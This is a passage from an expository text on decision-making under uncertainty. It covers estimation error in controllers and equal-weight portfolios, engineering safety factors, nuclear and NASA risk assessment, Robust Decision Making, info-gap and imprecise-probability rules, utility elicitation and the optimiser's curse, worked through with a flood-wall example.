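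Lee and colleagues applied this to a variant of Doyle's plant with an unknown input strength. They reduced the penalty on control effort and the variance of the measurement noise together. When both are small, cutting them by a factor of 100 makes the cost about a thousand times as sensitive to errors, while a fixed experiment provides about as much information as before. The designer then needs roughly a thousand times as much data to get equally close to the optimum.

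The obvious method is to estimate the model and then treat the estimate as correct. This does as well as any other method in the limit of abundant data, but when data is scarce, a fixed robust controller that ignores it can do well. The better approach therefore depends on how much data is available. Investors face the same choice, with far less opportunity to run experiments.

### Equal weights

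An investor with N assets can estimate their average returns μ and the matrix Σ of their variances and covariances, then choose the portfolio weights w that maximise

wᵀμ − (γ/2) wᵀΣw

where γ is her aversion to risk. The solution is proportional to Σ⁻¹μ. Alternatively, she can ignore the data and put 1/N of her money in each asset. DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared equal weights with 14 optimising models on seven datasets. None of the models was consistently better on new data, whether they measured risk-adjusted return, the certain return that an investor would accept instead, or the amount of trading required.

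An earlier draft, *1/N* (2006), shows how a small error can distort the optimum. Two assets each return 8% on average with a volatility of 20%, and their correlation is 0.99. The best portfolio has half of each. If the investor wrongly estimates the first asset's return as 9%, her weights are proportional to 9 − 0.99 × 8 = 1.08 and 8 − 0.99 × 9 = −0.91. Scaled to add up to 100%, they are 635% and −535%, so she borrows and sells the second asset to buy more of the first. Her true average return is still 8%, but her volatility rises from 20% to 26%.

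The damage was often greater on real data. The table shows monthly *Sharpe ratios*, the average return above the risk-free rate divided by its standard deviation. The later figures, which allow for trading costs, come from a replication, *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark* (Gelmini and Uberti, 2024).

| Assets | Optimum in hindsight | Estimated optimum | Equal weights |
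|---|---|---|---|
| US sectors, 2006 draft | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| US sectors, data to 2023 | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| National markets, 2006 draft | 0.21 | −0.07 | 0.13 |
| National markets, data to 2023 | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| US shares by size and value, with four factors, 2006 draft | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| US shares by size and value, with four factors, data to 2023 | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.19 |

The optimum in hindsight is far better than equal weights in every row, so choosing the weights well could have improved the results. In most rows, the loss from estimation error was larger than that gain. Gelmini and Uberti found more models that beat equal weights than the original study had, but none that did so systematically. Even the portfolio with the high figure of 0.42 does worse than equal weights on another measure. It was worth a certain return of 0.34% a month to the study's investor,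 compared with 0.80% for equal weights.

DeMiguel and colleagues also calculated how much data the basic optimising model, which estimates everything from past returns, would need before it could be expected to beat equal weights. Using figures typical of US shares, they found that it would need about 3,000 months (250 years) for 25 assets and 6,000 months (500 years) for 50. Investors commonly use five or ten years. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer made the 500-year figure famous, though *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy*, a blog post, warns that the research behind his story is messier. In their draft, DeMiguel and colleagues say they are using equal weights as a benchmark, not recommending them.

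Kritzman, Page and Turkington (2010), in *In Defense of Optimization*, blamed the inputs. The models in such studies forecast returns by extrapolating from short recent periods, which often gives implausible results. When Kritzman and colleagues used longer histories, or even made-up but plausible assumptions, optimised portfolios usually beat equal weights on new data. Kritzman, Page and Turkington (2025) repeated the argument on the website of State Street, which sells investment services, and added that investors who use equal weights treat all information about returns and risks as worthless.

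DeMiguel and colleagues partly agree, since they also identified estimates of average returns as the main source of error. Some of their better-performing models left out those estimates and used only variances and covariances, with short selling banned. Longer histories may not be enough, however. Gelmini and Uberti fitted the models to all the data available up to each decision and still found none that systematically beat equal weights. The remaining suggestion is that investors supply plausible assumptions of their own, as a Bayesian would. This is good advice if the assumptions are good, but DeMiguel and colleagues found that standard Bayesian corrections brought little improvement.

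### When a simple rule should win

Yuan and Zhou (2024), in *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive*, derive a condition that explains the long waits. Let SR be the highest possible Sharpe ratio and δ the fraction of it that equal weights achieve. With N assets and T months of data, both large, equal weights beat the basic estimated optimum if

N/T > (1 − δ²) / (1 + δ²/SR²)

For a monthly SR of 0.144 and δ of 85%, the right-hand side is 0.78%, so the investor needs about 3,200 months for 25 assets and 6,400 for 50. These numbers depend heavily on δ. For 25 assets, she would need about 430 months if equal weights achieved half of the best ratio, and more than 11,000 if they achieved 95%.

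According to *Optimal Portfolio Size* (2025), in theory a wider choice of assets can only help, but in practice each added asset brings more quantities to estimate and can worsen performance on new data. Yuan and Zhou found that when assets are few relative to the months of data, a mixture of equal weights and the estimated optimum beats equal weights alone.

The same comparison applies to controllers. In the limit studied by Lee and colleagues, estimating the model and optimising for it costs Tr(H·F⁻¹)/(2N) more than the true optimum after N runs. If a fixed rule costs b more than the optimum, it has the advantage until N reaches about

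Tr(H·F⁻¹) / (2b)

Suppose that, with data from N runs, the estimated optimum loses 600/N on average and the simple rule loses 2. The simple rule is better for the first 300 runs and worse afterwards. The formula is only a rough guide when N is small, because a bad estimate can lead to an unstable controller and an unlimited loss. It also assumes that the plant stays the same while the data accumulate. An investor who needed 250 years of returns to get stable estimates could not make the same assumption about the market, because her data would include companies that no longer exist.

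A simple rule should therefore win when data are scarce, many quantities need estimating, the optimum is sensitive to errors in those estimates, and the rule is already close to the best. The last condition is easy to forget because equal weights satisfy it so well. The datasets consisted largely of sectors, national markets and other ready-made portfolios, so even a careless mixture was widely diversified. The simplest rule for Doyle's plant, leaving the input at zero, fails this condition because both states then grow without limit.

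## Choosing without trusted probabilities

An investor who distrusts her estimates can spread her money evenly across investments. Engineers can handle the same problem by making a structure stronger than their calculations require. A design's *safety factor* is its calculated strength divided by its design load, the greatest load the engineer plans for.

Suppose the town's flood wall has a gate, and a steel rod must hold it shut against a force of 200 kilonewtons, about the weight of 20 tonnes. The steel begins to stretch permanently at 250 newtons per square millimetre, so the rod needs a cross-section of at least 200,000/250 = 800 square millimetres, or a diameter of 32 mm. With a safety factor of 2, the engineer doubles the cross-section, which increases the diameter to 45 mm. This rod still holds if the force is 30% greater than she expected, the steel is 20% weaker and rust has removed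 2 mm all round. The remaining 41 mm can withstand 264 kilonewtons, slightly more than the force of 260 kilonewtons.

She did not have to say how likely any of these misfortunes was. The same margin gives some protection against a welder's mistakes, flaws in the theory of how rods fail, and kinds of failure nobody has thought of. But it works only on dangers that extra strength can resist, so a thicker rod does not help if someone forgets to close the gate.

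### Should probabilities replace safety factors?

In *probabilistic design*, the engineer calculates how likely the rod is to fail and makes it thick enough to keep that probability below a target. Suppose the load has a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 30, the strength has a mean of 400 and a standard deviation of 40, and both follow independent normal distributions. The surplus of strength over load then has a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of √(30² + 40²) = 50. The rod fails if the surplus falls more than four standard deviations below its mean, and the probability of this is about 1 in 32,000.

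Now suppose the supplier has a 1 in 1,000 chance of delivering steel with half the intended strength. A rod made from that steel has an even chance of failing, so the overall probability of failure rises to about 1 in 1,900. An engineer who leaves this possibility out of her model understates the risk by a factor of 17.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has complained that decision theorists treat real hazards like casino bets. A roulette player knows every number on the wheel and the odds of each, whereas an engineer may not even have a full list of the ways her structure could fail. *Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) points out that engineers design for safety partly to cope with hazards that have no meaningful probability. *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?* (Doorn and Hansson, 2011) concludes that engineers need both probabilistic calculations and safety factors. Calculated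 risks help them set priorities and judge the effect of safety measures, but in most applications the uncertainty is too great to give an objective probability of failure. Safety factors are still essential for dangers that the calculations leave out.

Supporters of probabilistic design can reply that a safety factor hides a trade-off between cost and risk. If the standard deviations in the example were 60 and 80, the same factor of 2 would leave a failure probability of 2.3%, about 700 times higher. Someone who sees only the factor cannot tell these cases apart. She may even think a high factor makes the structure perfectly safe, as some engineers still do, according to *Risk Analysis in Civil Engineering*. Perfect safety would require infinite resources, so every design carries some risk.

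The gate shows why it helps to make the trade-off explicit. Suppose a failure would cost 100 million, and the engineer could raise the safety factor to 2.5 by using a thicker rod, with the strength still varying by 10% of its mean. Under the original model, the thicker rod would save about 3,200 on average, so it is not worth buying if it costs 10,000 more. Once the model includes the supplier's possible mistake, the thicker rod saves about 43,000 and is well worth buying. The engineer can use the calculation to work out what the extra steel is worth, but only if she has thought of what could go wrong.

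A Bayesian would say she should therefore put all her doubts into the model. Vrouwenvelder (2014), in *Reliability based structural design*, accepts that a Bayesian analysis should in principle handle every uncertainty, but observes that structural engineers still supplement it with quality assurance and separate measures for robustness.

Engineers also use probabilities to choose the safety factors themselves. Many codes now set *partial* safety factors, which increase the design load and reduce the assumed strength separately. *Safety Factors IEC 61400-1 ed. 4 background document*, written for the international wind-turbine standard, explains that committees used to set such factors by judgement and experience, but had come to use reliability calculations as well over the previous 20 to 30 years. The designer of a tower can then apply a factor without calculating the probabilities that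 the committee used to choose it. This fits the view in *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules* that these rules are methods for making decisions and not criteria of rightness. Clausen and Cantwell suggest there that people use the rules partly because they are simple and partly because a decision often cannot wait.

### Distrusted numbers

Nuclear regulators in the United States have come to use calculated risks much as Doorn and Hansson recommend. To estimate the probability of an accident, engineers draw a *fault tree*, a diagram of the combinations of breakdowns that could cause it. Suppose a reactor loses its cooling if two pumps both fail, and each pump fails one time in 100. If the failures are independent, the probability of losing both is 1 in 10,000. But if the pumps share a power supply that fails one time in 1,000, the probability is about 1 in 900. An engineer who leaves the supply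 out of the tree underestimates the probability by a factor of eleven and doesn't learn that a second supply would do far more good than a third pump.

In 1975 a three-year study known as WASH-1400 applied fault trees to whole reactors. According to *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a short history by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), officials wanted to convince the public that accidents were very unlikely. The study's summary presented low probabilities with more confidence than the limited data justified. A review committee led by the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible", and in January 1979 the NRC disavowed the summary.

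Two months later, an accident destroyed a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. WASH-1400 had found that small coolant leaks and operator mistakes contributed significantly to the risk of a meltdown, and both played a part in the accident. The study's ranking of dangers had proved more useful than its overall probabilities. In its January statement, NRC (1979) had still supported wider use of risk assessment where the data were good enough, and in 1995 the NRC adopted a formal policy of increasing its use. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Perspective on NRC's PRA Policy Statement* (2021) explains that calculated risk is meant to complement the older deterministic approach, which requires margins and back-up systems whatever the calculated probability of needing them.

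NASA resisted for longer. In IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989), a former official recalls that a contractor put the chance of landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely at less than 5%. According to the official, the head of NASA then stopped the work for fear of the harm the figure could do. (NASA's own guide to risk assessment prefaces the story with "Legend has it".) Six of the seven crews NASA sent to land on the Moon did so, and all seven came home, so if the contractor did give that figure, it was far too low. NASA had some reason for its distrust, and it went on to design the space shuttle by engineering judgement.

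But NASA still had to produce probabilities when it planned to launch a spacecraft carrying plutonium. Its 1985 analysis put the chance of a fracture in a booster's casing or joints at 1 in 100,000. At that rate, as the physicist Richard Feynman pointed out, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. An outside study had already estimated from the record of earlier rockets that boosters failed about once in 100 launches. In January 1986, on the shuttle programme's 25th flight, hot gas burned through a booster joint and destroyed Challenger.

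*NASA's Understanding of Risk in Apollo and Shuttle* calls the decision to abandon risk analysis the ultimate cause of the shuttle disasters. This claim is hard to establish because NASA had the outside estimate and did not act on it. But the episode shows that an agency can replace a calculation with judgement and end up with a worse estimate. NASA began experimenting with probabilistic risk assessment after the accident, and NASA (2004) set out formal requirements for using it.

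### Robust Decision Making

Pumps and rockets have records of past failures, but someone choosing a climate policy for the next fifty years has much less evidence to use. Under *deep uncertainty*, the evidence does not support agreed probabilities, or even an agreed model. In *Tough enough?*, the philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) describe an influential scale of increasing uncertainty. At the shallowest level, people can state their uncertainty in statistical terms. At a deeper level, they can list the possible outcomes but cannot give them probabilities. At the deepest level, they do not know what they are ignorant of.

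Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed *Robust Decision Making* for such problems around 2000. They accept that people should maximise expected utility when risks are well defined, but when uncertainty is deep they recommend *robust satisficing*, which means choosing an option that performs acceptably across a wide range of plausible futures. In an early application, *Carrots and sticks for new technology*, Robalino and Lempert (2000) asked whether governments should reduce carbon emissions with a tax alone or also subsidise cleaner energy.

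They began with a model of the things they were uncertain about. Simulated producers choose among energy technologies with high, medium and low emissions. The producers differ in what they want from a technology and in how much risk they will take. Producers learn about a new technology from others who have used it, and it may become cheaper as more of them adopt it.

The model has more than 40 parameters, many of them poorly known. Robalino and Lempert set a plausible range for each, rather than assigning probabilities, and looked for combinations that fitted the energy mix and emissions of 1995. They also required a new technology to take at least 20 years to grow from 1% to 50% of the market, which still allowed it to spread faster than energy technologies had in the past. A computer search found 1,611 such combinations. The emissions they implied for the following century ranged from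 about 1 billion to more than 30 billion tonnes a year.

Each of the three strategies adapts to events. Under *Tax-Only*, a tax of $100 per ton of carbon rises by 5% a year but returns to $100 if the economy stops growing. Under *Subsidy-Only*, the government pays part of the cost of low-emission technologies. The subsidy ends permanently once they have half the market, or if they have not reached a fifth of it after 15 years. *Combined* uses both policies.

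Testing the strategies in every possible future would have taken too long, and nobody could have made sense of the results. Robalino and Lempert therefore used the 1,611 combinations to find which parameters most affected whether low-emission technologies would succeed. They chose four: how quickly costs fall with use, how much producers learn from one another, how averse producers are to risk, and how much their preferences differ. They added a fifth, the damage from climate change, and compared the strategies on a grid of values for these five, with the other parameters at their averages.

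Their measure was *regret*, the difference between the result of a strategy and the best result that any of the strategies would have achieved in the same future:

regret(a,s) = maxᵦ V(b,s) − V(a,s)

Here V(a,s) is the present value of economic output from 1995 to 2045 if the government follows strategy a in future s, and b ranges over all three strategies. A strategy with low regret is never far behind the best one, even in a future where every strategy does badly.

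Tax-Only had the lower regret when producers were similar, learned little from one another and gained little from falling costs. When these effects were larger, Combined did better, because the subsidy encouraged early adopters whose experience and purchases helped everyone else. Combined also made output less variable in those futures. Robalino and Lempert found no case in which a subsidy alone was viable.

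They brought in probabilities only at this stage, by asking how likely the wider benefits of early adoption would have to be for a government to prefer Combined. The answer was about one chance in three. People who disagree about the exact probability can still agree on a policy if they all put it well above a third.

Finally, Robalino and Lempert searched about 5,000 points across the full range of parameters for counterexamples. Apart from the futures they already knew about, Tax-Only did better only where producers learned nothing from one another, where they learned little and had identical preferences, or where energy costs had no effect on growth. In some other futures, random variation was too great to tell which strategy was better. The search varied the model's parameters but kept its structure, including the assumption that producers learn by sampling one another at random. Robalino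 and Lempert admit that this assumption is almost certainly false.

### Three rules for the flood wall

The flood-wall table is small enough to apply such rules by hand. The lowest bill is 10 million in a mild flood, 30 million in a moderate one and 70 million in a severe one. Subtracting these from each wall's bills gives the regrets:

| Wall | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Maximum regret | Highest bill |
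|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 20 | 140 | 140 | 210 |
| Medium | 20 | 0 | 20 | **20** | 90 |
| High | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60 | **70** |

Three rules that don't use probabilities give different answers here. *Minimax regret* selects the option whose largest regret is smallest, which is Medium. *Maximin* selects the option with the best worst case, which is High. Robust satisficing, with the earlier limit of 100 million on any bill, accepts both.

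The council has to decide what it wants to avoid. Maximin chooses High, which suits a town that could not survive a bill of 90 million, even though High costs 40 million more than Medium unless the flood is severe. Minimax regret suits a council that expects voters to compare its choice with what it could have done. Robust satisficing does not settle the final choice, and its answer depends on the cost limit. If the limit is 80 million, only High stays within it in every state.

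### Distance from a single estimate

*Info-gap decision theory*, which the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed, starts from one estimate of an uncertain quantity and measures how wrong it could be before an option became unacceptable. Let ũ be the estimate, C(q,u) the cost of option q if the true value is u, and c the highest acceptable cost. The robustness of q is

α̂(q) = the largest α such that C(q,u) ≤ c for every u within α of ũ

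The agent sets c and chooses the most robust option. A robust control designer fixes the set of possible errors in advance, whereas an agent using info-gap theory finds the largest set each option can withstand.

Suppose the council estimates the probability of a severe flood at 0.1, assumes that mild floods are always twice as likely as moderate ones, and wants an expected cost of at most 60 million. Low meets this limit until the probability of a severe flood reaches 0.2, and Medium until it reaches 0.5, so their robustness is about 0.1 and 0.4 respectively. High costs 70 million whatever happens, so it fails even if the estimate is right. But if the council raises its limit to 75 million, High meets it at every probability and becomes the most robust choice. The council can therefore see how much protection it gives up by insisting on a lower cost.

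The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich objects that info-gap theory tests designs only against values near one estimate, although it is meant for people whose estimates may be badly wrong. Suppose the council estimates the river's peak flow at 1,000 cubic metres a second, but anything from 500 to 5,000 is plausible. One design for the gate works only between 800 and 1,200. Another works at every flow except those between 1,100 and 1,150, which make it shake dangerously. The first design has a robustness of 200 and the second 100, so the theory ranks the first higher, even though it works over only 9% of the plausible range and the second works over 99%.

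A defender can say that the council should worry most about flows near its estimate. That is sensible if the true flow is more likely to be near the estimate than far from it, but then the council is relying on a judgement of probability. If the estimate is little better than a guess, the council has no reason to start there. Sniedovich's objection also seems to rely on a judgement of probability, because comparing 9% with 99% gives equal weight to every part of the range.

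### Sets of probabilities

*Imprecise probabilities* are a middle option between using a single probability function and using no probabilities at all. They represent an agent's beliefs by the set of all probability functions that her evidence allows. Philosophers sometimes picture this set as a committee in which each member has definite opinions.

Suppose the council cannot choose between a wetter estimate of the probabilities of the three kinds of flood (0.6, 0.3 and 0.1) and a drier one (0.8, 0.15 and 0.05). Its committee of probability estimates then contains both of these and every mixture of them. Across the committee, the expected cost ranges from 26 to 42 million for Low and from 33 to 36 million for Medium, and is 70 million for High under every estimate.

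| Rule | Permitted walls |
|---|---|
| *Liberal*: the wall is best according to at least one member | Low, Medium |
| *Maximal*: no other wall is better according to every member | Low, Medium |
| *MaxMinEU*: the wall's highest expected cost is the lowest | Medium |
| *Conservative*: the wall is best according to every member | None |

Another rule, *HurwiczEU*, takes a weighted average of each wall's highest and lowest expected cost. Here it selects Medium if the highest expected cost gets more than about 54% of the weight, and Low if it gets less.

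All these rules reject High, so the council can make some progress without agreeing on probabilities. Mogensen and Thorstad object that the rules give individual members too much power. Under Liberal, one member can make an option permissible even if all the others think it is a mistake, and under Conservative, one member can block an option. MaxMinEU considers only the most pessimistic view of each option, and HurwiczEU considers only the most pessimistic and the most optimistic.

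Robust satisficing takes account of all the mixtures. If the council accepts an expected cost of up to 40 million, Medium stays within that limit under every mixture, while Low exceeds it under those closest to the wetter estimate. But a limit of 30 million would favour Low, which meets it under a quarter of the mixtures, over Medium, which meets it under none. The choice no longer depends on a single mixture, but it does depend on the limit the council sets.

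### A hidden probability measure

Mogensen and Thorstad consider whether robust satisficing is a criterion of choice or a decision procedure. A decision procedure needs evidence that it works. The many bridges and buildings designed with safety factors provide such evidence, but nobody can yet observe the long-run results of policies chosen with Robust Decision Making. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore ask mainly whether robust satisficing is plausible as a criterion.

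Its appeal comes from a worry about best guesses. The philosopher John Broome advises policy-makers who lack firm evidence about the climate to estimate the probabilities as well as they can and maximise expected value. But a policy that is best on their estimate may be disastrous on others that fit the evidence equally well. If one unfavourable estimate were enough to rule a policy out, almost no policy would survive, so the objection must be that *too many* of the other estimates count against it. Judging what is too many requires a way to measure sets of estimates, and such a measure looks very much like a probability.

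The history of the idea supports this suspicion. Advocates of Robust Decision Making cite as an inspiration the *domain criterion*, which Martin Starr proposed in 1966. It gives equal weight to every possible assignment of probabilities and selects the option that is best on the largest share of them. Starr openly treated that share as a probability. Applied to the flood wall, his rule favours Medium:

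| Wall | Share of assignments on which it is best | Share if "severe" becomes two states |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 7% | 1% |
| Medium | **82%** | **73%** |
| High | 11% | 26% |

In the last column, the council lists severe spring floods and severe autumn floods as separate states. High's share more than doubles, although nothing about the river or the walls has changed. The effect of equal weighting therefore depends on how the possibilities are divided.

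A probability over probabilities also tends to reduce to an ordinary one, as Savage pointed out. If the council thinks the wetter and drier estimates are equally likely to be correct, it should give a severe flood a probability of 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.075. It can then maximise expected utility in the usual way, although the method was meant for people who have no such probability.

Mogensen and Thorstad suggest that a measure over a set is a probability measure only if exactly one member of the set is true or correct. James Joyce and others who defend imprecise probabilities hold that the right response to vague evidence is to have equally vague opinions. On this view, the whole committee represents what the council should believe, and no single member is correct. The share of members who accept a wall is therefore not the probability that the wall is acceptable, just as a candidate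 with 60% of the vote does not have a 60% probability of being the best.

They are not sure that this succeeds. Researchers who use these methods often call the probabilities "unknown", which suggests that a correct set exists. Most applications also count futures rather than probability functions, and exactly one future will happen. For example, to compare the strategies at different odds, Robalino and Lempert divided the probability of a world with wider benefits evenly among five points on their grid. An uneven division could have given different odds.

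The council can call an option robust without using any measure if the option passes in every future, as Medium and High do with a limit of 100 million. With a limit of 60 million, no wall passes in every kind of flood, so the council must decide how much each failure matters. Most options will fail in at least one future if the collection of futures is large enough.

### Why settle for satisfactory?

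A council could want a robust choice without wanting to satisfice. Starr's rule counts the cases in which an option is best, so it combines robustness with optimising. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore ask why robustness should favour options that are merely good enough.

Simon's house seller took the first good offer because waiting for another had drawbacks. This usual reason for satisficing does not apply to the council, which already has all three walls to choose from. Nor does the council have to agree with the philosopher Michael Slote, who argued that people may choose something good enough even when they know of something better that is just as easy to get. It can require a wall to be robustly satisfactory, and use other grounds to choose among the walls that meet this requirement.

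Mogensen and Thorstad find a better reason in the theory of voting. If the committee members are voters, Starr's rule is *plurality voting*, in which each votes for her favourite option, and robust satisficing is *approval voting*, in which each votes for every option she finds acceptable. Suppose 60% of voters prefer a tax with a subsidy and 40% prefer a tax alone. Under plurality voting, the mixed policy wins. But if the ballot offers two mixed policies, one with a larger subsidy and one with a smaller, each may get 30%, and the tax alone wins with 40%. Under approval voting, most supporters of one mixed policy would also vote for the other, so offering two would not cause both to lose.

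Vote-splitting matters even more in a decision than in an election, because an analyst can divide one option into as many versions as she likes. In the last column of the table, Medium has 73% of the assignments. If she replaced it with three almost identical designs that split that share equally, each would have about 24%, and Starr's rule would select High with 26%. If she counted acceptable costs instead, each design would do about as well as Medium did.

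This protection requires a fixed threshold, such as a bill of 100 million, that does not depend on which other options are available. Regret does depend on them. Suppose someone proposes moving the lowest houses for 120 million, of which a national fund would repay 110 million after a severe flood. The lowest possible bill for a severe flood is now 10 million, so Medium's maximum regret rises from 20 million to 80 million, while High's stays at 60 million. Minimax regret now selects High instead of Medium, even though the proposal that caused the change is itself rejected, with a maximum regret of 110 million. With a fixed limit of 100 million, Medium and High still pass in every state.

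For this reason Mogensen and Thorstad reject regret as the measure of what is satisfactory, although it is standard in Robust Decision Making. Lempert and colleagues defend it, arguing that decision-makers want choices that will not look foolish beside the alternatives in hindsight. Mogensen and Thorstad think it matters much more that irrelevant options should not affect the choice, especially when the aim is to avoid a catastrophe. If runaway warming made the planet uninhabitable and no policy could have prevented it, every policy would have zero regret despite the catastrophe.

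The argument supports approval voting over plurality voting, which is a weak alternative. Other voting methods might do better than both without using a threshold. Mogensen and Thorstad regard this as the greatest obstacle to justifying the link between robustness and satisficing.

### Framing the choice

A council might benefit a good deal from these methods without adopting their rules. Mogensen and Thorstad report the philosopher Casey Helgeson's argument that research on deep uncertainty is mainly about how to frame a decision. Philosophers usually start with a given set of options, states and outcomes and ask how to choose. A Robust Decision Making analysis helps people set out these elements, by finding the conditions in which a plan fails and prompting them to think of a better one. Lempert and colleagues accept this description, and say that their method does not determine the best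 strategy.

In the flood-wall case, Low does well unless the flood is severe. An analyst who saw this might suggest building stronger foundations, an option the original table left out, so that the town could raise the wall if the river's behaviour changed.

Helgeson's distinction has limits, because how an analyst frames a problem depends on what she thinks a good decision is. If she looks for high regret, she will show the council the conditions in which each wall does worst compared with the others. If she looks for bills above 100 million, she will show it the conditions in which the town could be ruined. Her choice may affect which walls the council then tries to improve.

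## When the utility function is uncertain or wrong

A council without agreed probabilities can fall back on thresholds or worst cases, but it still needs some way to tell good outcomes from bad ones. Its utility function can fail in three ways. The council may never have decided how to weigh shops against lives, its preferences may be settled but poorly measured, or its stated objective may leave something out, such as the village downstream that receives the water a flood wall diverts. Careful questioning can correct a bad measurement, but it cannot uncover a preference that does not exist, and precise answers about money will not reveal that the village was left out.

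### Asking people for their utilities

Decision analysts *elicit* utilities by asking people to compare gambles with sure things. Suppose an analyst wants to know how bad the town's treasurer thinks each possible bill would be, on a scale from 0 for 10 million to 1 for 210 million. She can name a certain bill of 110 million and ask what chance of paying 210 million instead of 10 million would be equally bad. Or she can name an even chance of paying 10 million or 210 million and ask what certain bill would be equally bad. If the treasurer answers "an even chance" to the first question and "150 million" to the second, he has equated the same gamble with two different bills.

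People often contradict themselves like this when the form of the question changes. The analyst can point out the conflict and ask the treasurer to think again. If the treasurer then settles on one answer, the conflict came from the way his preference was measured, but if he keeps wavering, he may have no definite preference to measure.

*Sensitivity analysis* shows whether the conflict matters. Suppose the harm of a bill of x million is ((x − 10)/200)ᵏ, where a higher k means more dread of large bills. The treasurer's first answer implies that k is 1, and his second implies that it is about 1.9. If mild, moderate and severe floods have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, Medium is the best wall for every k in that range, so the analyst can stop. If the probabilities are 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, Low is best when k is below about 1.24, and Medium is best when it is above. She then needs to ask him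 only whether he would rather pay 125 million for certain or take an even chance of paying 10 million or 210 million. If he prefers the certain bill, the town should build Medium.

If he can't answer, the council can use a rule that needs only the order of the outcomes. One such rule is *quantile maximisation*, which judges an option by one point in its distribution of outcomes, such as the median. The paper *Quantile Maximization* derives this rule from axioms like Savage's. With the second set of probabilities, Low has the smallest median bill, Medium has the smallest bill at the 90th percentile, and High has the smallest at the 97th. Squaring the harm of every bill would not change these results. But the council still has to choose a percentile, and the rule ignores how bad the outcomes get beyond it.

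Economists often don't ask people about their preferences. They infer them from choices, as Naudé notes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making* (2023). But a choice reflects beliefs as well as values, so a town that once refused to pay for a high wall may simply have thought severe floods were rare.

It also matters whose utilities the analyst measures. Several countries compare medical treatments by the *quality-adjusted life years* they provide, where a year of healthy life counts as 1 and death as 0. Many sighted people would give a year of blindness a low score, which implies that blind people's lives are worth less. Officials' decisions imply such values even if they prefer not to state them. A council that refuses to price children's lives still has to decide how much to spend on making schools safe in an earthquake, and its decision implies a price, perhaps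 a lower one than it would be willing to defend.

Some critics think utility functions have problems beyond the difficulty of measuring them. Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that they run into difficulty when an agent has several objectives that cannot be reduced to one another. *Conceptual problems with utility functions*, an online essay, objects that values are part of the process of deciding, not only a ranking of outcomes. Its example is the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and both get nothing if the other refuses. Many splits are possible, and people use a sense of fairness to settle on one.

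A commenter replies that the utility function can include fairness. That works for someone who already knows how much money she would give up for a fair split, but not for someone who works this out while considering the offer, because she has no weight to assign to fairness beforehand.

### The optimiser's curse

Even if an analyst's estimates are right on average, she will tend to overrate the option she chooses. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect the optimizer's curse. Let μᵢ be the true value of option i, meaning the expected utility that an analysis with unlimited time and money would find, and let Vᵢ be her estimate of it. Each estimate is unbiased, meaning that Vᵢ averages μᵢ for any given true values.

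Suppose she chooses option c, which has the highest estimate, while option b is truly the best. V_c is then at least as high as V_b, and μ_c is no higher than μ_b, so

V_c − μ_c ≥ V_b − μ_b

The right-hand side averages zero because the true values alone determine which option is b, and the estimate of b's value is unbiased. Her disappointment, the left-hand side, therefore averages zero or more.

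The size of the effect is easiest to find when n options are all worth exactly 0 and their estimates have independent, standard normal errors. The chosen estimate is then the highest of n random draws. It falls below x only if every draw does, which has probability Φ(x)ⁿ, where Φ(x) is the probability that one draw falls below x. With φ as the density of a single draw, the average of the chosen estimate is

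∫ x · n · Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ · φ(x) dx

If several projects are all worthless and the estimates of their value have independent, normally distributed errors with the same standard deviation, the highest estimate will on average be 0.56 standard errors above zero for two projects, 0.85 for three and 1.54 for ten.

The optimizer's curse weakens when the options' true values differ. With true values of −1, 0 and 1, the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time, and her average disappointment is 0.54. The original paper gave 0.22 because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected. The curse also weakens when estimates share the same errors. If every plan for an oil field relies on one estimate of the oil underground, an error in that estimate raises or lowers the estimated values of all the plans together.

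Oil engineers had already met a closely related problem. According to Thaler (1988), three engineers at Atlantic Richfield first described the *winner's curse* in 1971. When several companies bid for the same drilling rights, the one that most overestimates their value is likely to bid highest, so the winner tends to pay too much.

An analyst who takes the option with the highest estimate may be disappointed without having made a mistake. If all the options are worth 0 and she has to take one, she loses nothing by choosing this way. But if she could do nothing instead, she might pay for a worthless project. She may also choose badly if some estimates are rougher than others, because a rough estimate is more likely to come out high by accident.

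Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence and combine it with a prior probability distribution for the true value. Suppose the true values of such projects have mean m and standard deviation τ, and the errors have mean 0 and standard deviation σ, all normally distributed. The revised estimate is

m + [τ²/(τ² + σ²)] · (V − m)

This *shrinks* the estimate towards the average, m, and shrinks it more when the error is larger. Suppose flood schemes are worth 5 million on average, with a standard deviation of 4 million. A careful study, with an error of 2 million, values scheme A at 10 million. A quick one, with an error of 8 million, values scheme B at 14 million. The revised estimates are 9 million for A and 6.8 million for B, so A now ranks above B.

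If the prior and the error model are right, shrinkage removes the curse. Each revised estimate is then the average true value of all schemes with the same evidence. The analyst uses only that evidence to pick the highest estimate, so her choice introduces no new bias.

If the prior is wrong, some of the optimiser's curse remains. In the example of three worthless options, the right prior has no spread and shrinks every estimate to 0. An analyst who believes true values vary as much as her errors will only halve each estimate, and her average disappointment will be 0.42. Among the flood schemes, B ranks first if τ is above about 8.4.

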